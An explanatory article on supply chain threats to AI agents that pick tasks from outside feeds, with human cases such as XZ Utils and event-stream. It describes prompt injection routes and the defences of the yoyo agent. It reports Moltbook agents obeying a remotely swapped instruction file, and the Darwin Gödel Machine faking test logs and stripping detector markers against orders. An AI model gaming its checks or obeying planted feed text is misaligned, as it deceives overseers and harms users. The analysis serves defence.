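# Supply chain attacks on AI agents that choose their own work from outside feeds

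## What is an agent that sets its own agenda from outside feeds?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read, write, execute code and act over many steps. Many agents wait for a person to give them a task. A feed-driven agent instead picks its next task from feeds, which are outside sources it checks repeatedly, such as an issue tracker, a preprint server, a catalogue of add-ons or a social network. Anyone who can write to the feed can influence what the agent does next, and often this requires only a free account.

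Supply chain attacks, which reach a target through something it already relies on, are an older problem in software development. Programs rely on dependencies, which are pieces of software or content that other people made. These usually come from a registry, a public catalogue of packages. Each package has a maintainer, a person with the authority to accept changes and release new versions. In a long con, an attacker does useful work for months or years to gain trust, then abuses it. In change after approval, an attacker submits something harmless and alters it after it has been checked. Defenders use pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version so that later changes do not arrive automatically, and provenance, a verifiable record of where an item came from, who made it and how it changed. A feed-driven agent has ordinary software dependencies, and it also depends on the content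 it reads.

Some of these agents are self-improving, meaning that they alter their own code, memory, skills or model weights based on what they have read or done. (A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task.) The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent at step *t* as a configuration *A*ₜ with two parts, the model's parameters *θ*ₜ and a scaffold *Σ*ₜ of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Together, these determine how the agent behaves. The survey defines self-improvement as an operation by which the agent commits updates to either part. If the agent updates its scaffold based on experience that includes a stranger's post, that post influences *Σ*ₜ₊₁, and therefore the agent's behavior, until somebody reverses the change.

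### Collect, rank, act, keep

The working day of a feed-driven agent has four steps, and outsiders can reach each of them in a different way.

The agent first collects new posts, papers or packages. Outsiders supply these, so they control the wording. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's post as one sequence of text, and has to tell them apart. Poisoning also enters at this step. It means planting false or harmful material in data that an agent will learn from or rely on, and it doesn't require an instruction.

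The agent then ranks the incoming items, because there are more than it can handle. Often the agent or its operator uses a ranking signal, a measure such as votes, stars, downloads or citations, to decide what deserves attention. Outsiders produce those numbers too, and one party can run many false identities (Sybil accounts) to imitate independent support. A ranking can also depend on the state of the feed itself. *Adding Weighted Task Selection to a GitHub Agentic Workflow* (Syme, 2026) describes a repository assistant that weights its choice of work by the state of the backlog. It labels issues when many are unlabelled and turns to engineering when the backlog is clear. This rule is sensible, but it also lets people shift the assistant's priorities merely by filing issues.

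When the agent acts, it writes code, posts replies or installs packages. At this stage, outsiders can influence it through the description of the job and through whatever it fetches to do the job. The potential harm depends largely on the permissions the operator has granted.

Last, the agent keeps something from what it reads. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a study of agents whose self-improvement goes wrong in unintended ways, looks at how such agents change their model, memory, tools and workflow. It found the risk to be widespread, even in agents that run on top-tier models. What an agent keeps can outlast the post it came from. It also affects the ranking step, because an agent with a memory uses it to judge what matters next time.

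### A coding agent that takes requests

yoyo-evolve runs this whole loop in public. It is a coding agent, written in the language Rust, whose source sits on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its developer, who publishes as yologdev, dates its birth to 28 February 2026, when it was an example program of about 200 lines. By mid-June the project page, yologdev's *yoyo*, gave a count of more than 100,000 lines and 3,800 tests, with no human author for any of the code. The overall aim is fixed. yologdev set the agent the goal of rivalling Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, and left the route open.

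The documentation for yologdev's *yoyo-agent 0.1.7*, released around April 2026, describes an agent that works in sessions roughly eight hours apart. In each session it reads its own source, checks GitHub issues (public posts in which users report bugs or ask for features), plans some improvements, makes them and runs the tests. It commits the change if the tests pass and reverts it if they fail. Every four hours, on a separate schedule, it reads the project's discussion threads and joins in. A daily job condenses the lessons from this activity, including conversations with strangers, into files that load into every later prompt. The web is another feed, because the instructions in yologdev's *scripts/evolve.sh*, the script that runs each session, direct the agent to find out online what competing products can do.

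That script also fetches up to fifteen open issues that carry the label for community input. A second script, published with *yoyo-agent 0.1.7*, settles which of them the agent will see:

1. It sets aside issues on which no human has replied since yoyo's last comment, and comes back to them only if nothing else is active.
2. It gives each remaining issue a net score, thumbs-up minus thumbs-down, and sorts the issues by it.
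3. It admits every issue from a sponsor with priority, however many there are.
4. It fills two further places from everyone else's issues. The highest score takes one, and a random draw among the next ten takes the other.

When at least eleven non-sponsor issues are active, the top one is certain to appear, each of the next ten has a one in ten chance, and anything lower has no chance in that session. The random draw means that less popular requests sometimes get read, which wouldn't happen under a strict ranking.

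The rule had already changed once by then. *yoyo-agent 0.1.0*, the first published version, was more generous to ordinary users in one respect and also showed the agent less outside text.

| | *yoyo-agent 0.1.0* | *yoyo-agent 0.1.7* |
|---|---|---|
| Places per session | Three | Two |
| Sponsors' issues | Count towards the three | Come on top of the two |
| Chance for ranks two to eleven, with enough active issues and no sponsors | Two in ten | One in ten |
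| Comments shown with an issue | None | The last three |
| Issues where yoyo spoke last | Fill spare places | Appear only if nothing else is active |

Money thus counts as a ranking signal here, alongside votes. yologdev publishes a price list in which issue priority starts at $5 a month, and a one-time payment can bring forward an extra session. Many open-source projects similarly give paying users faster answers. Here, two separate groups, voters and sponsors, can openly and legitimately influence what a self-modifying program works on.

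Selection determines what the agent reads, but the agent decides what to build in a later planning step. The planning instructions that yologdev published rank community issues below failed builds, gaps relative to competitors, bugs the agent found itself, replies to its own requests for help, and its own backlog. The planner must respond to every issue it sees, but it may decline to implement one if it explains why.

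### What the safeguards cover

Because anyone can write an issue, the selection script cleans the text before the model sees it. It encloses each issue between markers that contain a fresh random 32-character string, and deletes any copies of those markers from the issue itself. Making the markers unpredictable is meant to stop a writer from faking the end of the issue and passing off the rest as the operator's instructions. The script also removes HTML comments, which GitHub hides from human readers but leaves in the raw text, and cuts issue bodies after 500 characters and comments after 200. The text begins with a warning that the content is untrusted user input, and an instruction to learn from it what users want and write an independent implementation. The first published version already had the markers, the HTML comment removal, the limit on issue bodies and the warning.

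Stripping and cutting the outside text work regardless of the model, because the model never reads what the code has deleted. The markers and the warning only show the model where the outside text begins and how to treat it. The script can't make the model comply, so whether it does depends on its training.

Removing hidden comments also brings what the model reads closer to what human visitors read. This helps because yologdev relies on those visitors to vote down spam and attempted prompt injections, and its documentation tells them "You're the immune system." Votes therefore serve both to rank requests and to police them, which works as long as the voters are numerous, attentive and real.

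After the agent has done its work, the session script runs more checks. It rejects any change that touches a list of protected files, including the selection script, several core skills and the file that sets out the agent's identity. It then builds the program, runs the tests and passes the change to a second agent for a three-minute review. yologdev's *Safety & Anti-Crash Guarantees* explains that without the protected list, the agent might "improve" its own safety checks in a way that weakens them. The list should therefore also stop yoyo from rewriting the rule by which it picks requests in response to a popular request. The remaining checks test whether the code works and matches the task, and the reviewer can also fail a change that introduces a security problem. The reviewer is not asked to assess whether the task was worth doing or who wanted it done.

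The selection rule seems to have stayed in place in later releases. The June 2026 page from yologdev still includes net votes and sponsor priority, and yologdev's notes for version 0.1.15, which cover late May to 10 July, list no change to issue selection. Release notes can omit small script edits, so the number of places or the odds may have changed. Three release tags from 26 August are about three hours apart, so if each marks a session, the agent now runs more often than every eight hours.

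Anyone can also start another yoyo. yologdev's *Grow Your Own Agent* explains how to copy the project, edit the two files that define the new agent's goals and personality, and give it permission to read and write both code and issues. The copy includes the rest of the project, including the selection script, so one developer's choice about ranking can become the default for agents whose owners never thought about it.

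### Instructions from a remote file

yoyo's designer treats the feed as suspect. The agents that joined Moltbook in January 2026 worked on the opposite principle. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, built around OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people connect to their messaging apps and often to their email. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, explained how an agent joins. Its owner sends it a link to a skill. The skill has the agent store a few files and add an entry to its list of recurring tasks, under which it fetches a file from the Moltbook site whenever four hours or more have passed, and follows what the file contains. The site's home page counted 32,912 agents when Willison wrote, on 30 January.

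This routine has only one source, so ranking plays no part in it. An attacker wouldn't need to hide an instruction in the file, because the agent already treats the file as instructions. An agent's owner who read it on the day of installation learned what the agent would do that day, but whoever controls the site can replace it before the next fetch. Willison warned, without reporting an actual attack, that users have to hope the site's owner never turns malicious and the site is never hacked. The arrangement makes it very easy to change the file after the agent's owner has approved it. Pinning the file to one version would have defeated its purpose, which was to let the site update the agents' routine.

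Once on the network, the agents encountered a second feed that looks more like yoyo's, made up of other agents' posts with votes attached. Many posts were idle musings about consciousness. Some were practical, and Willison singles out one in which an agent explained how it had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone, with a link to a setup guide. Another agent could learn from that post, as any reader could, even though it contained no command to do so.

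### A benchmark instead of a feed

An agent can improve itself without a feed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the company Sakana AI built with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, rewrites its own code as yoyo does but takes its direction from fixed tests. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that would change itself only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes and measures the results.

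Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. The system picks an agent, has it modify its own code, scores the result on a set of programming problems and adds the new agent to the archive, where it can become the parent of others. It sometimes picks a lower-scoring agent over the current best, because some mediocre agents turned out to have strong descendants. Over the run, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from GitHub projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Control versions without self-modification or without the branching archive did worse. The experiments ran in isolated environments, under human supervision and with strict limits on web access.

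The SWE-bench problems that the Darwin Gödel Machine works on began as GitHub issues, the same sort of text that yoyo reads. But researchers fixed the set of issues in advance, so a stranger who files a new issue or votes on an old one doesn't change what the Darwin Gödel Machine tries to get better at.

Giving an agent a fixed target instead of a feed closes off one route by which its aims can go astray, but this system still took shortcuts without any outsider interfering. Sakana AI caught it producing a fake log that made it look as though it had run its tests and passed them. The log then became part of its context, and it went on to treat its own changes as tested. When the researchers set it to fix this problem, using a score that detected faked tool use, some versions got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone.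 The researchers found out because the archive preserves the history of every change.

### Commands and priorities

An outsider can slip a command into an agent's feed so that the agent does something its operator never asked for. The outsider can also influence what the agent treats as important, so that it does its ordinary job on a subject the outsider chose.

Most of yoyo's input safeguards are meant to stop commands. They are based on the assumption that the danger is in the text, such as a hidden comment, a forged boundary, or an order disguised as a request. Even that danger is hard to remove. Willison judged in January 2026 that the newest models had become better at spotting malicious instructions but were still a very long way from guaranteed safety. A defence against such commands at least has a clear goal, which is to let the agent read a post without obeying it.

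Influence over an agent's priorities is a different problem. Suppose an issue asks yoyo to support some file format. The request is accurate and free of tricks, and it has the most votes, so the agent may build the feature. The votes may have come from users who want the feature, as the designer hoped, or from one person with a private reason for wanting that code in the program. The agent gets the same text and vote count either way, and a filter that examines the issue can't tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in who voted and why.

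When an outside request influences yoyo's choice of task, the stakes are usually low for a single feature in a single session. The agent writes its own implementation, the tests must pass, and human maintainers have always taken requests from strangers whose motives they could not check. These points are less reassuring as the loop repeats, because yoyo can commit its changes without a person approving the choice of task, runs several times a day, and carries lessons forward. A request that a human project would spend an afternoon discussing can become code, then memory, then part of the context the agent uses to weigh the next request.

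The two kinds of influence also overlap. Every feature request is a kind of directive, and under yoyo's prompt the model must work out what the user wants without letting the text direct its behaviour. The model has to judge where one ends and the other begins while the text may be influencing that judgement. Moltbook had no such distinction, because the designers meant the agents to take orders from the file.

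Prompt injection is an intrusion that designers can try to block without giving up any of the agent's intended functions. But designers deliberately let in votes, sponsorships and bug reports, because an agent that ignored them would be of little use to the people around it. For example, yologdev tells visitors that "yoyo's growth isn't just autonomous — you can influence it," directly above the voting instructions and price list.

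## How have patient attackers won trust in open-source projects?

Human maintainers accepted work from strangers long before yoyo did. An open-source project publishes its code and accepts changes from people the maintainer may know only by username. Contributors who keep sending good changes tend to gain authority, and most of them deserve it. The best-documented exception is someone using the name Jia Tan, who spent more than two years helping XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems rely on. Jia Tan gained the right to publish the project's releases, then published two that contained a backdoor.

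### One maintainer and a helpful stranger

Lasse Collin and others designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and Collin then maintained the software largely alone. Much of the later attack on the project took place on a public mailing list and in the project's repository, which stores its code and every recorded change, or commit. Russ Cox, then a researcher at Google, collected the dated evidence in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

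Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. A second followed a month later, then several more. Cox finds nothing wrong with them, even in retrospect. Collin merged the first commit under Jia Tan's email address in February 2022.

In April an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had accepted four others. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for his slowness and mentioned that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role. Kumar kept complaining in June and called for a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later Ens sympathised about Collin's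 health and suggested that he hand over part of the work. By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data from old breaches. In Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, the security company Kaspersky adds that Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied the project's records in *Wolves in the Repository* and counted eight newcomers to the mailing list during this phase, six of whom posted at no other time. They found no direct link between the accounts, so the evidence for a single operator remains circumstantial.

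The complaints were persuasive because they were partly true. Patches did wait a long time, as Collin acknowledged. Getting help was a sensible response, and the only obvious candidate was Jia Tan, who was already doing the work. The other accounts only had to make the delay feel intolerable to Collin, who already felt bad about it, and didn't need to vouch for Jia Tan's character.

Jia Tan then gained authority in small steps. Collin added Jia Tan to the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022, and in November he changed the address for bug reports so that they went to both of them. By 30 December Jia Tan was merging changes directly. Cox dates the first release that Jia Tan built to 18 March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux date it to 13 December 2022. In January 2024 the project's website moved to a page that Jia Tan controlled.

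This standing also counted outside the project. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, continuously tests open-source programs for errors, and in March 2023 Collin approved a change that made Jia Tan its primary contact for XZ. That July, Jia Tan asked the service to leave one feature of XZ out of its tests. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a listed contact with a history of contributions to the project, and that it was soon approved and merged. Cox allows that the request may have been innocuous on its own, but the backdoor turned out to need that feature.

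### Two releases and a slow login

Jia Tan added the hidden backdoor to the repository on 23 February 2024 and published version 5.6.0 the next day. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in. Collin, who posts on GitHub as Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both release packages.

To reach those servers, the releases first had to get into Linux distributions, the collections of software from which most people install Linux. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer and later filed a request with Ubuntu. On 25 March an account named "Hans Jansen" asked Debian to take the new version. The account had contributed one performance improvement to XZ in June 2023 and then disappeared. The backdoor later relied on that improvement. Other unknown accounts supported the request. When a Debian contributor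 questioned how the update was being introduced, one of these accounts replied by the next day that fixing the bug mattered more than a policy debate. Debian adopted the new version on 27 March.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor a day later, for unrelated reasons. He had noticed odd symptoms on his Debian machines over several weeks. His disclosure, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reports that a failed remote login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 without it. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ itself. Freund stresses that he is not a security researcher. He warned the distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings on the 29th, when the compromised versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. Przymus and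 Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Two weeks after the discovery, Fortune (2024) called the attack "probably a state-sponsored operation". Securelist considers whether Jia Tan was a small team, one person running several identities, or someone who earned the position honestly and whom others manipulated early in 2024. If the last explanation is right, the first two years were not a deception. Collin could not have told the difference at the time, because the visible work would have been the same.

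### Eight bad commits among hundreds of good ones

Przymus and Durieux set out to reconstruct how Jia Tan had behaved as a software engineer. They gathered 1,020 commits, 2,944 events from GitHub and 307 mailing-list messages, used a program to sort 91,263 changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations, and read the discussions by hand. Jia Tan was active from 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024, about two years and five months. (The study gives 2.6 years, which doesn't match its own dates.)

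Only eight commits carried malicious code, which matches Collin's count. Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than source code. Such work is useful and attracts little scrutiny, and it kept the account visibly busy. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and reviewed other people's code, and did all this reasonably well, according to the study. Over time, Jia Tan took over most of Collin's routine duties.

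Collin later reviewed each commit. His most common verdict in the review notes on Tukaani, the project's home site, is "OK". He also lists typos, a memory leak he had to fix, some additions he found pointless but accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting, and one change he disliked and reverted within days. The notes could describe the work of any competent, slightly stubborn colleague. The first commit he identifies as preparation for the backdoor dates from January 2024, and he notes that it closely resembles the legitimate code just below it.

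So a reviewer who examined every commit before that date would have found ordinary work and had good reason to trust the author more. During the attack itself, Jia Tan put the hidden material among test files, which people can't read the way they read source code. The part that activated it was only in the release packages that Jia Tan built. Collin notes that this part never entered the repository, so someone who read every commit perfectly would still have missed it.

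*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) summarises a meeting at which industry practitioners said that a reviewer can infer the intent of a commit only from its outcome, and that accidental bugs can cause the same trouble as deliberate ones. Jansen's performance improvement shows how hard it is to judge intent. Collin reworked it before Jia Tan merged it, and Przymus and Durieux still can't say whether it was a genuine contribution or part of the attackers' plan.

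### Searching the records for another Jia Tan

A contributor's whole history might reveal more than single commits, which reveal little. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) tested this idea on XZ Utils and 19 other projects connected to systemd, the Linux component through which the backdoor reached the login software. Nealon loaded the projects' public GitHub data into a graph database, which stores people, commits and projects as linked points, and searched for two patterns that commentators had noticed in Jia Tan's career.

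Nealon first searched for newcomers who had merged their own proposed changes without anyone else's review. Of 1,996 people who had proposed changes, 40 had done this at least once. Nealon kept those who first did it within 24 months of their first commit, and removed people who had joined more than four years ago and a few cases where the dates made no sense. Four names remained. Nealon then searched for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while being present for less than 20% of its history. After the same four-year cut, this search also produced four names.

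| Contributor | Months from first commit to first self-merge | Self-merged changes without review | Share of project's commits | Share of project's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan | 10 | 24 | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| A | 2 | 43 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| B | 7 | 7 | – | – |
| C | 20 | 3 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 7.2% | 16.7% |
| E | – | – | 18.4% | 18.3% |

Jia Tan was among the four people flagged in each search, and the five other people flagged across the searches were false alarms. Contributor A looks more suspicious than Jia Tan on the first measure, with nearly twice as many unreviewed merges and a much faster start. But A had taken over the project after meeting the previous maintainer in person, which contribution data doesn't show.

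Nealon considers both searches viable as a reason to look closer. An alert at Jia Tan's first self-merge, in December 2022, would have come more than a year before the backdoor. But the criteria came from the XZ case, so finding Jia Tan again is little evidence that they would find a different attacker, and the data included no second known impostor to test them on. At the rate of five innocent people in 19 projects, searching a thousand similar projects would also flag about 260 innocent people for somebody to investigate.

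Investigation also has limits. Nealon cleared D and E partly because their projects' files list them as maintainers, but XZ's files listed Jia Tan as one too. Unlike Jia Tan, D and E each had an email address or web page that connected them to an established organisation. Nealon warns against presuming guilt, since honest developers may use an alias or have little presence online.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) examines more signals, again with XZ as the only case. Jia Tan changed an average of about 132 lines per file, compared with about 47 for Collin. Jia Tan's influence across the codebase peaked around the time of the malicious changes, some of which came at unusual hours. Jia Tan's GitHub posts fell into two groups by wording, which the researchers take as a hint that two people shared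 the account.

These readings were made in hindsight. Harmless documentation and translation work can inflate line counts, and one person's writing may split into two groups when, for instance, the subject or mood changes. Welsh and colleagues acknowledge that harmless commits also came at odd hours. Some commits drew suspicion because of their time zones, but Collin explains in his notes that Jia Tan had merely recorded them in Collin's name, with his permission. The searchable record is also incomplete, because Collin and Jia Tan did much of their talking in private and Przymus and Durieux had no access to those conversations.

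Projects can also check contributors' identities. Participants in the government meeting summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) considered it important to know who had developed a piece of software. Lins and colleagues suggest requiring proof of legal identity when a contributor becomes a maintainer, and point to Debian, whose package maintainers verify one another's documents in person. They add that an attacker can steal an identity or bribe its owner, and that having to reveal their identities would endanger some developers of privacy tools.

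### An offer by email

Gaining control doesn't always take years. In 2018 Dominic Tarr gave away event-stream, a package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, to someone who had simply asked. Tarr had written it about seven years earlier, no longer used it, and had hundreds of other packages. In Changelog's podcast interview *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, Tarr recalled that the person emailed to say the package had been useful and to offer a few hours a week to maintain it. He remembered reacting with "Hell yes!" to the offer, which was the first of its kind he had received.

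The new maintainer took over at the start of September. On 9 September, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), they released a version that depended on a second package, later found to contain malicious code. The code targeted only a Bitcoin wallet called Copay and tried to steal the keys of accounts with large balances. It did nothing on other systems, which helps explain why so few people noticed. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) puts the number of downloads at eight million.

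A user named Ayrton Sparling reported the strange dependency on 20 November, after a tool that relied on event-stream started printing an unexplained warning. Tarr couldn't withdraw the bad version because he no longer had access to event-stream. He had removed his own access a few weeks after the handover because the package seemed to be in good hands. He had also given up about 340 old packages at that time, partly because it upset him to keep turning down strangers who asked for help. In the interview, Tarr said he believed the attack had failed completely, but npm reported that Copay had confirmed shipping several versions of its wallet with the malicious code.

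Many people blamed Tarr. He replied in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018) that sharing publishing rights had been common among JavaScript developers for years, and that this person had seemed to be trying to help. He compared maintaining a popular package to a promotion with far more responsibility and no pay rise. He wrote that people were happy to share the code, but nobody wanted to share the responsibility for it. Collin was in much the same position four years later, except that he kept working alongside his successor.

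### Approaches that failed

Two weeks after Freund's disclosure, the heads of two open-source foundations warned that XZ might not be an isolated case. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails came under different names but with overlapping GitHub-associated addresses. They urged the foundation to fix critical vulnerabilities in an unnamed project it hosted, and asked it to make the sender a maintainer despite little previous involvement. The foundation gave none of the senders access. Its staff saw a similar pattern in two projects outside the foundation, and alerted those projects' leaders and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

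The alert doesn't claim that the same people were behind XZ, or that the senders had a backdoor ready. The senders were also much cruder, since they asked for authority before doing any of the work. OpenJS had security policies and a council to receive the emails, while Collin had dealt with his correspondents alone.

Ginn and Arasaratnam list some warning signs that are visible in the record, such as endorsements from unknown accounts or urgency that pushes a maintainer to skip a check. They also advise maintainers to notice when an exchange leaves them feeling inadequate or guilty about not doing enough for the project. They consider such attacks hard to detect with software, and good support for maintainers the main deterrent. An attacker can also skip building trust and take over the account of someone already trusted. Harvey (2026), in *Be alert*, told developers of the Rust language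 about fake video calls meant to do this.

### What the trust was worth

| | XZ Utils | event-stream |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of trust | Patches, reviews and upkeep, with pressure from other accounts | An offer of help |
| What it unlocked | Merging changes, building and signing releases | Publishing releases |
| Time to gain control of releases | About 14 to 17 months from the first patch | One email exchange |
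| From malicious release to first report | 33 days | 72 days |
| What exposed it | Slow logins | A strange dependency |

How long an attacker needed seems to have depended more on how badly the maintainer wanted relief than on how important the software was. In both cases, the attacker behaved harmlessly until they had earned the permissions they needed to do harm, and those permissions also exempted them from checks. Both attacks were discovered when someone outside the project, who did not suspect the attacker, investigated a technical oddity the attack had caused.

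An agent that weighs a contributor's track record would share some of these conditions, though this is an inference from cases in which people made the decisions. The closest similarity is the basis of trust, because the agent would read the same public history that Collin saw, and until 2024 that history accurately showed useful work. A better model wouldn't help much if the record held no sign of an attack.

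Designers decide what a good record allows an agent to do, and some current proposals would allow a lot. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes strict limits for agents with low trust, while those with a high reputation "operate with minimal intervention", although a delegator can still set a higher bar for a high-stakes task. *AgentReputation* (2026) would use reputation to help govern which changes a project merges and how it manages supply chain risk. It ties reputation to context, so good translations wouldn't automatically qualify someone to publish releases. Separating reputation by context would have slowed Jia Tan down, but perhaps not enough, since Jia Tan had already published clean releases for about a year before the first bad one.

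Exhaustion is the condition least likely to carry over to agents. An agent has no hobby project it could feel guilty about neglecting, so messages like those from Kumar and Ens would have to influence it in another way, perhaps by looking like evidence of demand. But the person who runs the agent may well be exhausted, and may have delegated the decision for that reason.

Two years of credible work used to take a lot of effort, which gave projects some protection. It probably takes less now. In February 2026 the maintainer of a JavaScript database received an email from an AI agent that offered to contribute and cited more than six changes that OpenClaw, the assistant behind Moltbook, had already merged. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the security company Socket saw this kind of "reputation farming" as a possible route to future supply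 chain attacks. Przymus and Durieux had already proposed crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody builds a reputation on work they didn't do.

Attacks on agents may also be harder to discover. Freund found a backdoor in a login program because it slowed down a machine he happened to be measuring. If a trusted contributor persuades an agent to adopt a bad priority or remember a false lesson, outsiders may have no comparable symptom to notice.

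*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that a contributor's reputation cannot fully replace evidence about a specific change. An agent following this principle could use a contributor's record to decide how soon to read a proposal, but it would apply the same checks to anything it installs or runs, whoever submitted it. In the XZ case, those checks would have had to cover the release package as well as the commits.

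## How does harm arrive through software that was already trusted?

Jia Tan had to win over Lasse Collin, but had no contact with most of the people who installed the backdoored XZ. Those running Debian's test versions accepted a routine update because they trusted Debian, which trusted the XZ project.

Anyone who installs a package trusts its authors, those of its dependencies, and those of whatever the dependencies rely on. This is called transitive trust. They also trust the computers that build each package from source code and, unless they pin every version, future updates.

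### Counting the parties to one installation

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Any of those maintainers could have added malicious code to what the developer installed. The developer also had to trust the registry itself and the services where maintainers store their code and build their releases, which these counts leave out. The figures are old, and the number of dependencies varies widely, with some packages having none.

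Suppose each of the 39 maintainers has the same probability *p* of losing control of their account in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁹, which is 3.8% if *p* is one in a thousand and 32% if *p* is one in a hundred. Both values of *p* are only illustrations. Independence is also a generous assumption, because attackers prefer popular packages and can use one stolen account to reach the next.

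### SolarWinds and the build server

In 2020, many US government agencies used Orion, network-management software sold by SolarWinds. Attackers got into the company's network and tampered with the system that builds Orion. They inserted their code during the build, so a reviewer could have read every line in the source repository without finding it. Part of the later XZ backdoor was also absent from that project's repository. SolarWinds signed the altered software, as it signed all its updates, and began shipping it in March 2020.

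SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of its software. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had pursued nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6% of 18,000. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which presumably wanted only a few of those networks. Thousands of other customers still had to find out whether the attackers had gone further into their systems.

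The security company FireEye disclosed the compromise on 13 December 2020 after investigating a break-in to its own network. The first bad update had gone out more than eight months earlier.

### node-ipc and its own maintainer

node-ipc is a JavaScript package that lets programs exchange messages. In early 2022 it had more than a million downloads a week. That March, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its maintainer released two versions that overwrote files on computers whose internet addresses appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. GitHub's security advisory states that the maintainer introduced the code and then removed it in the next version, which came out about a day after the first.

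Some later releases left a protest message on users' machines instead. The message reached people building websites with Vue, a popular framework whose command-line tool depended on node-ipc, a package many of them had probably never heard of.

The maintainer had every right to publish node-ipc and had done so honestly for years, so nobody had to steal an account or invent an identity. The identity checks that Lins and colleagues suggested after XZ would have confirmed that the right person was making the release. The number of computers that lost files is unknown, and the download figure is a poor guide to it because the destructive code was available only briefly and acted only in two countries.

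### Shai-Hulud and stolen credentials

The npm worm Shai-Hulud appeared in mid-September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found any that could publish to npm, it released infected versions of the developer's own packages without their knowledge, and anyone who installed those could spread the worm in turn.

On 23 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages. npm's owner, GitHub, had removed them by then, so the first outbreak lasted a little over a week at most. Package counts alone are a poor measure of harm. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, identified more than 150,000 malicious packages in a separate token-farming campaign, whose operators flooded the registry with new packages to earn rewards. The packages Shai-Hulud compromised were far fewer but more dangerous, because people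 already depended on them.

The worm, or a close relative of it, returned in a second wave in November 2025 and again on 11 May 2026. Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026) reports that the May campaign, which researchers named "Mini Shai-Hulud", poisoned about 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the main Python registry, within five hours. One was a library from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM, a tool that gives programs access to many companies' language models, was not affected by this attack because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the library.

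In August another campaign began with keyv and cacheable, two widely used npm projects, and spread to other maintainers mainly through stolen publishing credentials. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (2026) counted 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages by 4 August and said the list was still growing. Endor Labs sells security software, but its count is consistent with how the earlier outbreaks spread. In October, The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reported another infected package.

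### Three hours of axios

axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to request data over the web. Its lead maintainer lost control of it on 31 March 2026, after a deception that had begun about two weeks earlier. The maintainer's own account, quoted by Solar Designer (2026), in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, describes people who posed as the founder and staff of a real company. They invited the maintainer to a convincing online workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting a message appeared saying that some software was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and, through it, the npm account.

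The attackers used the maintainer's stolen account to publish two bad versions of axios, the first at 00:21 UTC. Both pulled in a dependency that had first appeared on npm less than a day before. Users noticed within about an hour and filed public reports, which the attackers deleted using the same account. Another member of the project pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the bad versions at 03:15.

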